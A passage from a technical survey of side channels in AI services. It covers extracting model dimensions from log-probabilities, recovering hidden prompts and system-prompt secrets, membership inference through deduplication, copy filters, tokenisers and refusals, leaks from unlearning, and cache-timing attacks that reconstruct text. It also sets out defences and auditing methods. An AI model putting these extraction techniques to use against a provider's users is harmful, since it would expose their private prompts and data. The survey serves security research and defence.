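They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because widths are traditionally powers of two and faulty outputs can only make a model look wider. About 500 corrupted lists would account for the difference. The upper limit is well supported, but the guess is weaker, because one of the widths OpenAI confirmed to Carlini and colleagues, 1,536, is not a power of two. They also inferred that the model had about 7 billion active parameters, which depends on the guess and on the model having ordinary proportions.

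An attacker who knows the space that a model's outputs lie in also needs fewer requests for later attacks. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that, for a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 800 requests are then enough to reconstruct a full list of probabilities, because the attacker can calculate the rest from the ones already known.

Attackers can use token probabilities to recover hidden prompts, which may belong to an application's developer or another user. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) showed that next-token probabilities contain a surprising amount of information about the preceding text. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) compressed each step's list of probabilities to roughly the model's width, which let them use many steps of a response at once. They then trained a second model to reconstruct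 the prompt from the compressed lists. It recovered 60% of coding prompts to Llama 2 Chat word for word, up from 17% with the best earlier method. With the newer Llama 3 Instruct, it recovered only 22% of the coding prompts and 5% of prompts from a more general set.

### What the providers changed

Carlini and colleagues notified the affected services in December 2023. Google changed its service after a 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. After that, OpenAI's logit bias still affected which token the model chose, but not the probabilities it returned. Anthropic had never offered logit bias and was not vulnerable.

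Users on OpenAI's developer forum noticed the change within days. In a thread called *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, one user also pointed out that the service now returned up to 20 log-probabilities instead of five. OpenAI had extended this output while blocking the combination with logit bias that made the attack cheap to run.

The attack remained possible, because an observer can raise a token's bias until the model chooses that token, and the bias needed reveals how far the token's score was below the top one. The best version of this method took 3.7 requests per score, compared with a quarter of a request before. Removing logit bias altogether would stop this method, but developers use the setting to control what a model writes. A provider could also mislead the observer by adding random numbers to the internal vector and extra columns to the matrix. Carlini and colleagues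 used this approach to make GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024.

### One probability at a time

*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can still learn from a service that does not let users set a logit bias and returns only the log-probability of the chosen token. Its attack, NightVision, repeatedly sends the same prompts, which mix characters such as emoji, Braille and mathematical symbols. These unusual mixtures make the model spread its probability across many tokens, so it chooses many different ones. Eventually the observer has log-probabilities for the same few thousand tokens after each of thousands of prompts, and can analyse them as before.

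On 32 open models, NightVision's estimates of model width were off by 23% on average. They were exactly right for four models and within 10% for 12. The average error was about 40% for the larger models, which had 4 to 30 billion parameters. Response times had already revealed the basic design of an OpenAI embedding model through its cache, and NightVision also uses them to estimate the number of layers and parameters. Those estimates were off by about 53% for models with at least 3 billion parameters, even when the width was known.

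The attack typically needed about 400 billion tokens per model, 12 to 190 times as many as the 2024 method. At $1 per million tokens, it would cost about $400,000 to roughly estimate something that once cost $2 to find exactly. Ellis and colleagues did not try the attack on a commercial service. They correctly conclude that current restrictions don't fully hide a model's design, but their results also suggest that the restrictions work fairly well.

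Other details are much easier to find. Rounding leaves gaps between the possible scores, just as it leaves gaps between the possible noise values in differentially private systems. Suppose a server stores scores in steps of 0.25 and returns the log-probabilities −1.13, −1.38 and −2.63. Adding 0.13 turns all three into multiples of 0.25, which reveals the step size. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues used this idea to identify a model's number format from a single request. They found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32-bit scores, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format.

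### What services still return

Access to token probabilities now depends on the model and the settings. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) requested log-probabilities from 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, each a single model from a single provider. Of these, 164 (23%) returned between 5 and 20 log-probabilities, including all the available xAI models and many open ones.

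According to the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, OpenAI has not offered log-probabilities for its reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, starting with o1-preview. Some later models can run with reasoning switched off. In a spring 2026 thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers found that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the log-probability of the chosen token in this mode. Requests for alternative tokens worked on GPT-5.1 but often caused a server error on the newer two. GPT-5.4 later returned 20 alternatives, so at least some of the errors were probably faults rather than deliberate restrictions.

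### What users lose without them

A developer who uses a model to sort customer complaints may want a person to check the doubtful cases. Log-probabilities are an easy way to measure that doubt. They also let the developer test calibration, meaning whether labels the model gives an 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. In January 2026, a developer trying to use log-probabilities this way reported in another forum thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, that they came back empty whenever the answer had to follow a fixed format.

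Without log-probabilities, one has to ask the same question many times and count the answers. If the true probability is 80%, an estimate from 100 requests has a standard error of 4 percentage points, whereas a single log-probability gives the figure directly. Researchers face the same problem when they evaluate models. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024), a study of how well GPT models understand source code, restricted answers to "Yes" or "No" and used the log-probability to gauge the model's confidence.

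Customers also lose a sensitive way of checking whether a provider has changed the model. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent the letter "x", asked for one token and compared the average log-probabilities from different periods. They used averages because the numbers vary slightly even when the model stays the same. On open models, the method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. Two methods that use only text would cost $146 and $332, and were less accurate overall.

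They then monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open models. None of the 37 were at OpenAI. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one of those, Nebius, said it made changes regularly. The test can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software.

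Text alone can still expose larger substitutions. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, identifies models by how often they give each answer to requests such as naming a random number between 1 and 100. One company's flagship model was indistinguishable from an open Qwen model. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for providers that secretly answer some requests with a different model. When a provider did this for 10% of requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of tests on honest providers. Packet sizes and timing can also help identify a model, but none of these methods is a good substitute for log-probabilities when the change is small.

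Removing token probabilities entirely seems unwise for most providers, because monitoring a model requires only a few log-probabilities, while the cheap attacks also required a logit bias that changed them.

### The same structure as a signature

The space that a model's scores lie in can also identify the model. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues compared an output from one training stage of a small open model with the spaces of that stage, other stages and similar models, and found that it fitted only the space of the stage that produced it. If a provider's probabilities change but the space stays the same, the provider may have changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the space changes too, the model's last matrix has changed.

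This signature is easy to forge, because anyone who can extract the space can invent scores that lie in it. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes one that is much harder to copy. Nearly all current models scale the internal vector to a standard size just before the last matrix, so the possible vectors lie on a sphere, which the matrix stretches into a many-dimensional ellipse.

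A simple model might have a vocabulary of three tokens and an internal vector of two numbers, a and b, scaled so that a² + b² = 1. It gives the tokens scores of 2a, b and a + b. When a = 0.6 and b = 0.8, the scores are (1.2, 0.8, 1.4). A forger who knows only that the third score equals half the first plus the second might produce (1, 1, 1.5). Those scores require a = 0.5 and b = 1, which makes a² + b² equal to 1.25, so they can't have come from this model.

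In a test with four open models, every output fitted the model that produced it several orders of magnitude better than it fitted the others. All known methods of forging the signature require an attacker to work out the whole ellipse. For a model of width d, this takes about d²/2 complete lists of scores, or 8.4 million for a width of 4,096. At September 2025 prices, collecting enough lists would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters priced like GPT-4 Turbo. Calculating the ellipse from those lists would take thousands of years for the largest of these models, though this is a rough extrapolation from widths of up to 256.

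The researchers suggest that a provider could give its ellipse to a trusted third party. If a user later sued over a harmful response and the provider denied producing it, the third party could check the response's token probabilities against the ellipse. But someone could splice genuine outputs together in a new order, and the provider could erase the signature by modifying the model. The check also needs probabilities for more tokens than the model's width, which means thousands at each step. The services in Chauvin and colleagues' survey returned at most 20.

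## Privacy filters that reveal what they protect

Even when a model's token probabilities are hidden, other software in the system can leak information. Before training, a developer may remove duplicate records from the data. Once the model is in use, other components split prompts into tokens, reject suspicious requests and block responses that copy the training data. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) showed that such components can leak far more than the model does on its own, even when they are meant to protect privacy.

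Most of these attacks are forms of membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record was in the training data. Membership is sensitive if, for example, every record came from a patient at an addiction clinic.

### Removing duplicates

Models memorise repeated data much more readily, so most developers of large models remove duplicates before training. Whether a record stays in the dataset then depends on which other records are in it.

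Suppose a company trains an image classifier on photos that users upload. An attacker has a copy of a photo of Anna's cat and wants to know whether Anna uploaded it.

1. The attacker uploads the same photo with the wrong label, "truck".
2. The company deletes every photo that occurs more than once, including all its copies.
3. If Anna uploaded the photo, both copies disappear. If she didn't, the attacker's copy stays.
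4. The attacker submits the photo to the finished model. If the model confidently classifies the cat as a truck, it learned from the attacker's copy, so Anna's photo was not there.

Some developers keep one copy of each duplicate instead. The attacker's copy then survives half the time even if Anna's photo was in the data. But if the software also removes near-duplicates, the attacker can upload eight altered versions of the photo. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical and 0.9 counts as a duplicate, each version scores 0.9 against the original but only 0.81 against the other versions. All eight stay unless Anna's photo is in the data, in which case the software groups them with it and keeps only one image.

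Debenedetti and colleagues tested this on 250 targets from CIFAR-10, a public collection of small images, using a popular open-source tool to remove duplicates. The table shows how many of the included targets they detected at a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000.

| Treatment of duplicates | Images the attacker added per target | Included targets detected |
|---|---|---|
| None (best earlier attack) | 8 | 6.3% |
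| Delete every copy | 1 | 98.0% |
| Keep one of several exact copies | 1 | 40.9% |
| Keep one of several near-duplicates | 8 | 90.4% |

They also describe a version of the attack for text that can reveal a missing detail, such as the diagnosis on a medical form whose other wording the attacker knows. Software for cleaning text often cuts out any long passage that occurs twice. The attacker submits pieces of the form with each possible diagnosis, and puts a different pair of marker phrases around the pieces for each diagnosis. The software cuts out the pieces with the right diagnosis because they match the real form, which leaves their two marker phrases side by side. The trained model then gives that pair an unusually high probability.

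### A guarantee that covers only the training

Removing duplicates before training can allow such attacks even when the training is differentially private. Differentially private training adds enough noise to hide the effect of one record, but when duplicates are removed first, one record can change how many others reach the training step.

Debenedetti and colleagues added 256 near-duplicates of a target image to CIFAR-10, removed duplicates and trained 128 models with differential privacy, some with the target image in the original data and some without. The datasets differed by one image before deduplication and by 256 after it. For training guarantees of ε = 1, 1.5 and 3, an attack on the models showed that the true values for the whole system were at least 7.5, 17 and 22. At an ε of 7.5, one person's data can make a result up to about 1,800 times as likely, compared with 2.7 times at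 an ε of 1.

The proof and the code were both correct, but the proof applied only to the data after filtering, whereas people care about the data the company collected.

Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf (2024), in *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing*, calculate the privacy loss of the whole process. For a simple query with Laplace noise, and under some simplifying assumptions, removing duplicates raises the privacy loss from ε to ε(1 + p), where p is twice the size of the largest group of near-duplicates. If no group has more than five members and ε is 0.1, the total is 1.1. But the calculation guarantees almost nothing for data like the attacker's, where adding one image can remove nearly all the others.

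A developer could refuse to train on such data, but the refusal might reveal that a certain record was present. Hu and colleagues therefore make the decision private too. Their method calculates how many records would have to change before the data became unsuitable, adds noise to that number and proceeds only if the result is high enough. They worked this out in full only for a method of compressing data, but they expect the same approach to work for removing duplicates.

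### Blocking copied text

Some language-model services block output that matches their training data. In the design that Debenedetti and colleagues examined, a filter checks each new token before the service sends it. If the token would complete a long enough match with the training data, the filter substitutes the most likely token that would not complete one.

An observer can use this filter to get a yes-or-no answer about any text the model can be led to repeat. Suppose the text is a long sentence ending in "under the blue mat":

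1. The observer writes the sentence several times in a prompt, then once more without "mat".
2. A capable model will almost certainly continue with "mat", because the prompt has established the pattern.
3. If "mat" appears, the filter found no match, so the sentence was not in the training data. If another word appears, the filter probably blocked "mat", so the sentence was there.

The observer's advantage is the probability of a block when the text was in the data, minus the probability of a block when it was not. For a perfect filter, the advantage is 1 − 0 = 1. If the filter randomly misses 10% of texts that were in the data and randomly blocks 10% of texts that were not, the advantage is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

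Random errors are a poor defence because they make the filter let through a tenth of the copied text and block a tenth of the text that wasn't copied. If the errors also change from one request to the next, an attacker who sends the same request three times and takes the majority result restores the advantage to 0.94. Private training doesn't help, because the filter compares the output with the original training data.

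The researchers tried this on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant with millions of users. They took code added at different times to tqdm, a popular software library, and looked for passages that Copilot reproduced with its filter off. They then turned the filter on and checked whether the same code still appeared. Copilot could still produce all the code added after October 2021, but much less of the older code. They concluded that the training data had been collected in October 2021, the same date as for other OpenAI models of the time. How the filter worked was not public, so strictly speaking the test dates the code that the filter checked against, which may not have been the training data.

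**Private keys.** The researchers recovered unknown text by guessing it one token at a time. They used GPT-Neo, a family of open models, and built a filter containing every 20-token sequence in its training data. They then added 1,000 secret cryptographic keys to the filter but not to the training data, so the attack could only get the keys from the filter. Starting from the standard first line of a key file, it recovered about 90% of them, with an average of roughly 340,000 requests.

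### Tokenisers and query filters

A tokeniser splits text into tokens. Developers usually build its vocabulary by repeatedly merging pairs of characters or fragments that often occur together in a large body of text. Frequent strings therefore get their own token, even if they are private. The vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, includes "TheNitromeFan", a Reddit username.

Some companies keep their models' vocabularies secret, but an observer can use a model's input length limit to test whether a string is a single token. Suppose the limit is 1,000 tokens. The observer writes "My favorite color is red", then 750 copies of the string, then "My favorite color is". If the string is one token, everything fits and the model answers "red". If it is two, the copies take up 1,500 tokens and the service cuts off the beginning, so the model can only guess the color. Recovering GPT-2's entire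 vocabulary this way takes about 820 million requests. Finding out how GPT-2 splits a particular text takes far fewer, about 30,000 per megabyte.

*Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a tokeniser's vocabulary to test whether a whole dataset went into building the tokeniser. Larger datasets were usually easier to detect. Commercial models' tokenisers, including OpenAI's o200k and DeepSeek-R1's, contain distinctive tokens that such an attack could use.

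Query filters can reveal other customers' requests, as prompt caches do. One filter protects image classifiers from attackers who send many slightly different versions of a picture until the model misclassifies one. It stores a fingerprint of every recent image from all users and rejects any new image that is too similar to one of them. Anyone who has a copy of an image can submit it, and a rejection reveals that somebody else has probably sent it. Debenedetti and colleagues tested 1,000 images that had gone through the system and 1,000 that had not, and correctly identified each image's group.

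The attacks on output filters, tokenisers and query filters need only ordinary requests. The attacks on duplicate removal are harder because the attacker must also add data to the training set. A related attack on federated learning, in which many users' devices train a shared model on their own data, also requires adding training data. It exploits a defence against sabotage that reduces the influence of devices that send very similar updates. In a small test with five devices, an attacker joined with photos of the same person who appeared in the target's photos and watched whether the model learned from them. In 85% of cases, this revealed whether the target was taking part, compared with 67.5% without the side channel.

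### Keeping the benefits

Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend removing duplicates. Repeated records are a serious privacy risk even when no attacker adds data, and differential privacy weakens exponentially as one person's record is repeated. But removing duplicates is not enough by itself, because *AttenMIA* (2026), a membership attack that uses a model's internal attention signals, worked about equally well on open models trained with and without duplicates.

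Output filters also prevent real copying. GitHub says fewer than 1% of Copilot's suggestions typically match public code, but even a rare match could cause a company legal trouble. When GitHub made its code-matching feature generally available, it noted that its promise to protect customers against legal claims covers those who block matching suggestions.

GitHub (2023) also announced an updated filter that avoids most of the leak. It compares a suggestion and its surrounding code, about 150 characters in all, with an index of public code on GitHub. A match reveals only that the code was public when GitHub built the index. Because GitHub refreshes the index only every few months, a match could still confirm that someone published code they have since deleted.

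The proposed repairs have different drawbacks:

| Component | Repair | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate removal | Include it in the privacy calculation | Weak guarantee if one record can remove many others |
| Duplicate removal | Use a private test to refuse unsuitable data | No model for some datasets |
| Output filter | Compare output only with public text | Private text can still get through |
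| Tokeniser | Build the vocabulary from public text | Specialised private text may need more tokens |
| Query filter | Keep a separate record for each user | An attacker can use several accounts |
| Query filter | Vary how many similar requests trigger a rejection | Debenedetti and colleagues suggest this but did not test it |

None of these repairs is satisfactory for an output filter that guards private data. Limiting requests would make a key much harder to extract, but an observer who already has a text needs only a few requests to check whether it is part of that data.

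### Refusals and moderation

ChatGPT provided a clear public example of a revealing refusal in late 2024, when users noticed that it broke off whenever it was about to write certain names. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) traced this to a fixed filter on the output. The filter didn't affect OpenAI's API, so anyone could tell that a name was on the list by comparing ChatGPT's response with the API's. One name belonged to Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had been in prison.

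A blocked name is weak evidence that the person complained. According to Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*, the name of Harvard professor Jonathan Zittrain was blocked although he had not asked for that. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged another name, David Mayer, by mistake.

Refusals can also reveal which documents a chatbot can look up. Developers often tell a chatbot that searches a private database to answer "I don't know" if it finds nothing relevant, which makes it less likely to invent an answer. An observer who has a document can test whether it is in the database by asking questions that only this document answers. In the attack in *Riddle Me This!* (2025), each correct answer counts as evidence that the document is there, and each "I don't know" counts as evidence that it isn't. *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) uses the same signal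 on a laboratory system explicitly instructed to abstain.

*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) found one commercially served model whose behaviour could let an attacker test guesses about a secret in its instructions.

Moderation filters can reveal which conversations they were trained on. Hughes, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers*, trained classifiers to recognise users in distress and other sensitive or harmful content. They focused on borderline conversations, reasoning that a classifier is likely to be confident about these only if it has memorised them. For the distress classifier, they detected 19% of the flagged training conversations with a 5% false-alarm rate.

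This was a laboratory test on open models. The attacker already had the text of each conversation and could see the classifier's exact probabilities. A real service that only allows or blocks a message would reveal less. Adding noise to the classifier's output reduced the leak, but filtering the training conversations by content did not.

### Deleting someone's data

Privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR let people ask a company to delete their data. Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on that data. The change can reveal the deleted data. Similarly, if a company publishes its total payroll before and after it removes Alice's record, the difference is her salary.

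Deleting one person's record can also expose someone who did not request a deletion. Suppose five employees earn 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 thousand, and the company publishes the median, 50. Alice, who earns 70, has her record deleted. If the company uses the lower of the two middle values, the new median is 40, which is someone else's salary.

*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can happen on a much larger scale. For some tasks, a company can publish one result with differential privacy, but if it updates the result perfectly after every deletion, an attacker who controls a few records can reconstruct almost the entire dataset.

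A simpler version of the attack, which needs many more records, shows how this works. The company counts how often each value occurs and publishes roughly how many of those counts leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The attacker has planted copies of every possible value in multiples of three and now deletes two copies of one value. The number of planted copies of that value now leaves a remainder of 1, so the value adds to the published total only if a real person has it too. Deleting a third copy resets the test. By testing many sets of values this way, the attacker can work out the real records even if each published total is slightly wrong.

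Cohen and colleagues propose that deletions should reveal nothing about the remaining people beyond what the original result and the deleted values already reveal. An exact total meets this requirement, although it doesn't protect Alice. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) describes a similar threat to trained models, in which users request a deletion and compare the model's behaviour before and after. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) presents attacks that need only the changed model to infer which category of data the developer removed.

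A model may also give odd answers about exactly the subjects it was made to forget. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, tested 11 unlearning methods on laboratory benchmarks. No single method removed the data while also preserving the model's other knowledge, hiding the deletion from outsiders and giving the provider evidence that it had worked.

The proposed repair keeps the original model and has it draft each answer. If the original model assigns the draft a much higher probability than the unlearned model does, the system rejects it and drafts another without reusing its content words. In the paper's tests, this hid the deletion about as well as retraining from scratch. But the original model still contains the deleted data. Questions about deleted data also tend to need more drafts, so unless the provider hides the extra time, the delay could reveal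 which data it deleted.

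## What the cases share: finding, testing and closing a channel

The eight cases differ in what leaks and who can observe it, but their causes are similar.

| Case | Secret | Observer | What the observer measures | Cause | Remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differentially private queries | Whether a person's record is in the data | Someone who submits queries | Running time, remaining privacy budget, last digits of the answer | Some records take longer to process, and rounding leaves gaps in the noise | Fixed time per row or random delays, and noise on a grid | Timing proofs assume an idealised machine |
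| Prompt caches | Whether someone else sent a text | Another customer | Time to first token | The server reuses stored work | A separate cache for each organisation | Leaks between users of one account |
| Resold model access | Whether someone else sent a text | Another customer of the reseller | Cached-token count, time to first token | Many customers' prompts go through one account | A customer label on every cache entry | The provider has to enforce the label |
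| Hidden cache hits | Whether a text matched someone else's | Another customer | Delays of a probe and of requests near it | Customers still share one cache | Hold each response until a miss would have been ready | Delays of neighbouring requests on small services |
| Encrypted streams | Topic or wording of a conversation | Someone watching the network | Packet sizes and gaps | The service sends text as the model writes it | Padding and batching | Long pauses and total length |
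| Speculative decoding | Topic or wording of a response | Someone watching the network | Tokens per round | Predictable text needs fewer passes | Packets of fixed size at fixed intervals | Total length |
| Token probabilities | The model's width and last matrix | Any paying customer | Log-probabilities | All scores come from a much shorter internal vector | Keep logit bias from changing the reported probabilities | Slower, costlier attacks |
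| Privacy filters | Whether a record is in the data | Any user, or someone who adds training data | Blocked text, refusals, the model's mistakes | The filter reacts to private data | Filter against public text, or include the filter in the privacy calculation | Weak guarantees, and private text that gets through |

In most of these systems, designers trying to save time or hardware, or to protect private data, chose a method whose behaviour depends on a secret. A prompt cache skips work only if an earlier prompt began the same way. An output filter that blocks private text must behave differently when that text appears. Token probabilities fit this pattern least well, because providers returned them deliberately and anyone could calculate the model's width from them.

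An optimization is harmless if it saves the same amount whatever the secret is. For example, sending exactly two tokens in every packet halves the number of packets without revealing which tokens were easy to predict.

### Two further examples

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of a set of subnetworks, called experts. Some designs limit how many tokens an expert processes per batch, so different customers' prompts compete for places. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) showed that one customer's text can fill an expert and change the answer another customer gets. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) used this effect to read a victim's prompt. The attacker fills an expert until one place is left, then guesses the victim's next token. A correct guess has the same priority as the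 real token, so whichever comes first in the batch gets the place, and swapping the two prompts changes the attacker's output. If the guess is wrong, swapping them makes no difference. The attack recovered 996 of 1,000 common English words, using about 100 requests per letter. But the researchers had to modify the model, Mixtral, which is open, and use only its first two layers. They also gave the attacker a copy of the model and control over the batch, and they call the attack infeasible against real systems at present.

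People often run a model on their own computer to keep its text private. The model produces each token as a number, and the processor looks up the corresponding text in a table. Processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, and each lookup pushes some older data out. Another program on the same processor core can fill this cache with its own data, wait for the lookup, and time how long the data takes to read back. The part that reads back slowly shows roughly where in the table the lookup was. Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026), in *Detokenization Leaks*, trained a language model to turn sequences of these readings into text, much as Weiss had done earlier with token lengths. In a controlled test, an AI judge found that 62% of the reconstructed openings had the same meaning as the original. On a live AI agent, OpenClaw, the figure was 30%. The spying program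 needs no special permissions, but it has to share a core with the model's software and first send the model some prompts of its own.

Both examples fit the pattern, since the limit on experts and the processor's cache both exist to save work. They are weak evidence that the pattern is general, because researchers who look for leaks in shortcuts are more likely to publish when they find one than when they don't.

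### Finding channels with a matrix

Designers can look for such leaks before anyone attacks the system. In *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology*, Kemmerer (1983) proposed a systematic way to do this, starting with a table that has a row for every attribute of every shared resource and a column for every operation. Each attribute needs its own row because programs may see different aspects of the same resource. For example, one program might be able to tell whether a file is locked, while another sees only its size.

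The analyst then marks each cell R if the operation refers to the attribute and M if the operation modifies it. A row can carry information between users only if it contains both letters.

Here is a small matrix for a model service whose customers can all perform the same three operations:

| Attribute | Send a prompt | Receive a response | Read the usage report | Possible channel between customers |
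|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of the prompt cache | R, M | R | (R) | Yes, through delays and the cached-token count |
| Queue of waiting requests | R, M | R | (R) | Yes, through delays |
| Query filter's record of recent requests | R, M | R | (R) | Yes, through rejections |
| The model's weights | R | R | (R) | No, because no operation changes them |
| A customer's own usage record | M | – | R | No, because nobody else can read it |

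The letters in brackets are indirect references. The usage report reads only the customer's own usage record. But sending a prompt adds an entry to that record, and the entry depends on what was in the prompt cache. Someone who reads the report may therefore learn about the cache, so the analyst adds an R in the cache row. The analyst repeats this step until it adds no new letters. Without this step, the matrix would miss the cached-token count, which revealed far more than timing did at some resellers.

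The same step also adds entries that may be harmless. The report reveals the state of the queue, for example, only if it includes processing times. Kemmerer therefore has the analyst examine each candidate and dismiss it in any of three situations:

- The two users are allowed to communicate anyway.
- The receiver learns nothing useful.
- The sender and the receiver are the same user.

For a timing channel, the receiver also needs a clock, and the sender must be able to change how long something takes for the receiver. Kemmerer used his matrix to look for covert channels, but it also works for side channels, because Alice's ordinary prompts change the cache whether or not she wants to tell Bob anything.

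According to lecture notes from UT Austin, the method works for storage channels, in which the receiver reads a changed value, but not for timing channels. In his paper, Kemmerer does find a timing channel with it, but only after adding a clock to the matrix and working out by hand how two programs could use it. He says this last step requires imagination.

A matrix also covers only what the analyst thought to include. A person watching the network performs none of the three operations above, so the matrix would omit packet lengths unless the analyst added a row for them and a column for listening to the connection.

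Kemmerer recommends repeating the analysis at each stage, from the first description to the finished code, because code introduces new limits. In his example, the design keeps a list of the programs that have a file open. If the code gives that list a maximum length, programs can fill it, and the resulting error can carry information. The limit on how many tokens an expert can process in a mixture-of-experts model opened a channel in much the same way. Kemmerer says the method increases confidence that the analyst has found every channel but doesn't guarantee it.

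### Timing tests

A matrix identifies possible channels, and measurement can show whether they leak in practice. The simplest test measures how long the system takes over many runs with one fixed secret and many with random secrets, in mixed order, and compares the two groups. The Stanford audit of prompt caches similarly compared times for cache hits and misses.

Reparaz, Balasch and Verbauwhede (2017), in *Dude, Is My Code Constant Time?*, introduced a small tool called dudect that does this for a piece of code. It can use Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between the two average times by the uncertainty in that difference:

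t = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂),

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two groups and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of timings. According to the documentation for dudect, a value above 5 means that there is very likely a leak. Its first example is a standard function for comparing two stretches of memory, used to check passwords. After 370,000 timings, t was 1,271.

Reparaz also tested two implementations of the encryption standard AES. The one that looks up values in a table leaked, while the one that works on individual bits did not.

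The tool runs on the actual machine and needs no model of the hardware, so it can detect effects that nobody predicted. But for a given difference in average times, t grows with the square root of the number of timings, so even a tiny difference eventually pushes t above 5. A large t therefore does not mean that the leak is large, and an auditor who wants to know how much an observer could learn has to estimate the advantage separately.

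A result below 5 is also hard to interpret. The leak may be too small to detect with the number of timings taken, or it may not affect the average. Suppose a program always takes 100 milliseconds with one secret, and takes 50 or 150 equally often with another. The averages are equal, so Welch's test finds no difference, even though an observer could identify the secret from a single timing. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which the Stanford audit used and dudect also offers, would detect the difference. But the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, which this test measures, would be only 0.5, while the observer's advantage is 1.

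The test also detects only differences in running time. CRoCS, a research group at Masaryk University that reviews such tools, points out that dudect would not distinguish two code paths that take exactly the same time. Someone observing the processor's cache might still be able to tell them apart.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier can use many measurements at once, such as the sizes of all the packets in a conversation and the times between them. If it does better than guessing on new data, there is a leak, and an observer could gain at least that advantage. A classifier's failure doesn't rule out a leak, because a better one might still succeed.

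A classifier's advantage cannot exceed the total variation distance between the two cases. An attack with an advantage of 0.2 therefore shows that this distance is between 0.2 and 1. An attack that does no better than chance leaves the possible range at 0 to 1.

In the processor-cache study, Weiss and colleagues first trained a classifier to identify each token from a single reading, and it was right less than 1% of the time. The language model, which used the whole sequence, recovered the meaning of most openings in the controlled test. An auditor who had tried only the classifier might have declared the channel harmless.

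A rough calculation explains the difference. The processor's cache has 64 sections, so a reading that reveals only which section a lookup touched provides at most 6 bits of information. Picking one token out of 32,000 takes about 15 bits. Each reading therefore leaves hundreds of candidates for a token, but few combinations of these candidates form sensible sentences.

Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, found a similar effect with records of which experts a model chose for each token. From such records, a simple network that examined one token at a time identified 63.1% of the tokens, and a stronger one that examined 32 tokens together identified 91.2%. The researchers took the records directly from an open model, so the test shows how much information the records contain, but not how easily an outsider could obtain them.

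Counting the possible outputs can also give an upper limit on how much information a channel carries. In that model, each of 24 layers uses 4 of 32 experts, so a record of which experts were used holds at most 363 bits per token. Nuriyev and Kulp estimate from the experts actually used that it holds no more than about 206. Identifying a token takes less than 18 bits, so neither limit rules out identifying every token from the record. Counting is more useful for very small channels, such as a filter that can only allow or block a message.

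### Proofs

A proof can rule out every attack that uses certain observations, including attacks nobody has invented. The best-known example for an operating system covers seL4, a kernel (the part of an operating system that controls access to the processor and memory). In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013) proved a form of noninterference for the 8,830 lines of C code that implement the kernel, and a computer checked every step of the proof.

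The work took about 51 person-months and found several possible channels, some of which surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. For example, seL4 deletes an object when the last permission to use it disappears, so one program could learn whether another still held such a permission. The researchers avoided this by requiring a spare copy of each permission that crosses between isolated groups of programs, so that the last copy never disappears.

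They also dealt with the refinement problem from the first section, in which a program can follow its specification and still leak. Their version of noninterference requires the specification to determine everything that a user can see. Making the specification precise enough to meet this requirement took 23 of the 51 person-months. The proof for the specification then also applied to the C code.

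But the proof does not cover detailed timing, because the hardware model doesn't include it. Murray and colleagues state that timing channels through shared processor caches certainly exist in seL4. The proof would not rule out an attack like the one in *Detokenization Leaks*, which reads a processor's cache by timing it.

The seL4 website's *What the Proofs Assume* explains that the confidentiality proof assumes a hardware model that captures every relevant channel, and adds, "We know this not to be the case." The theorem is still valid, but it applies only to channels in the model. The same assumptions apply to a later version of the proof for 64-bit Arm processors, announced in *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*.

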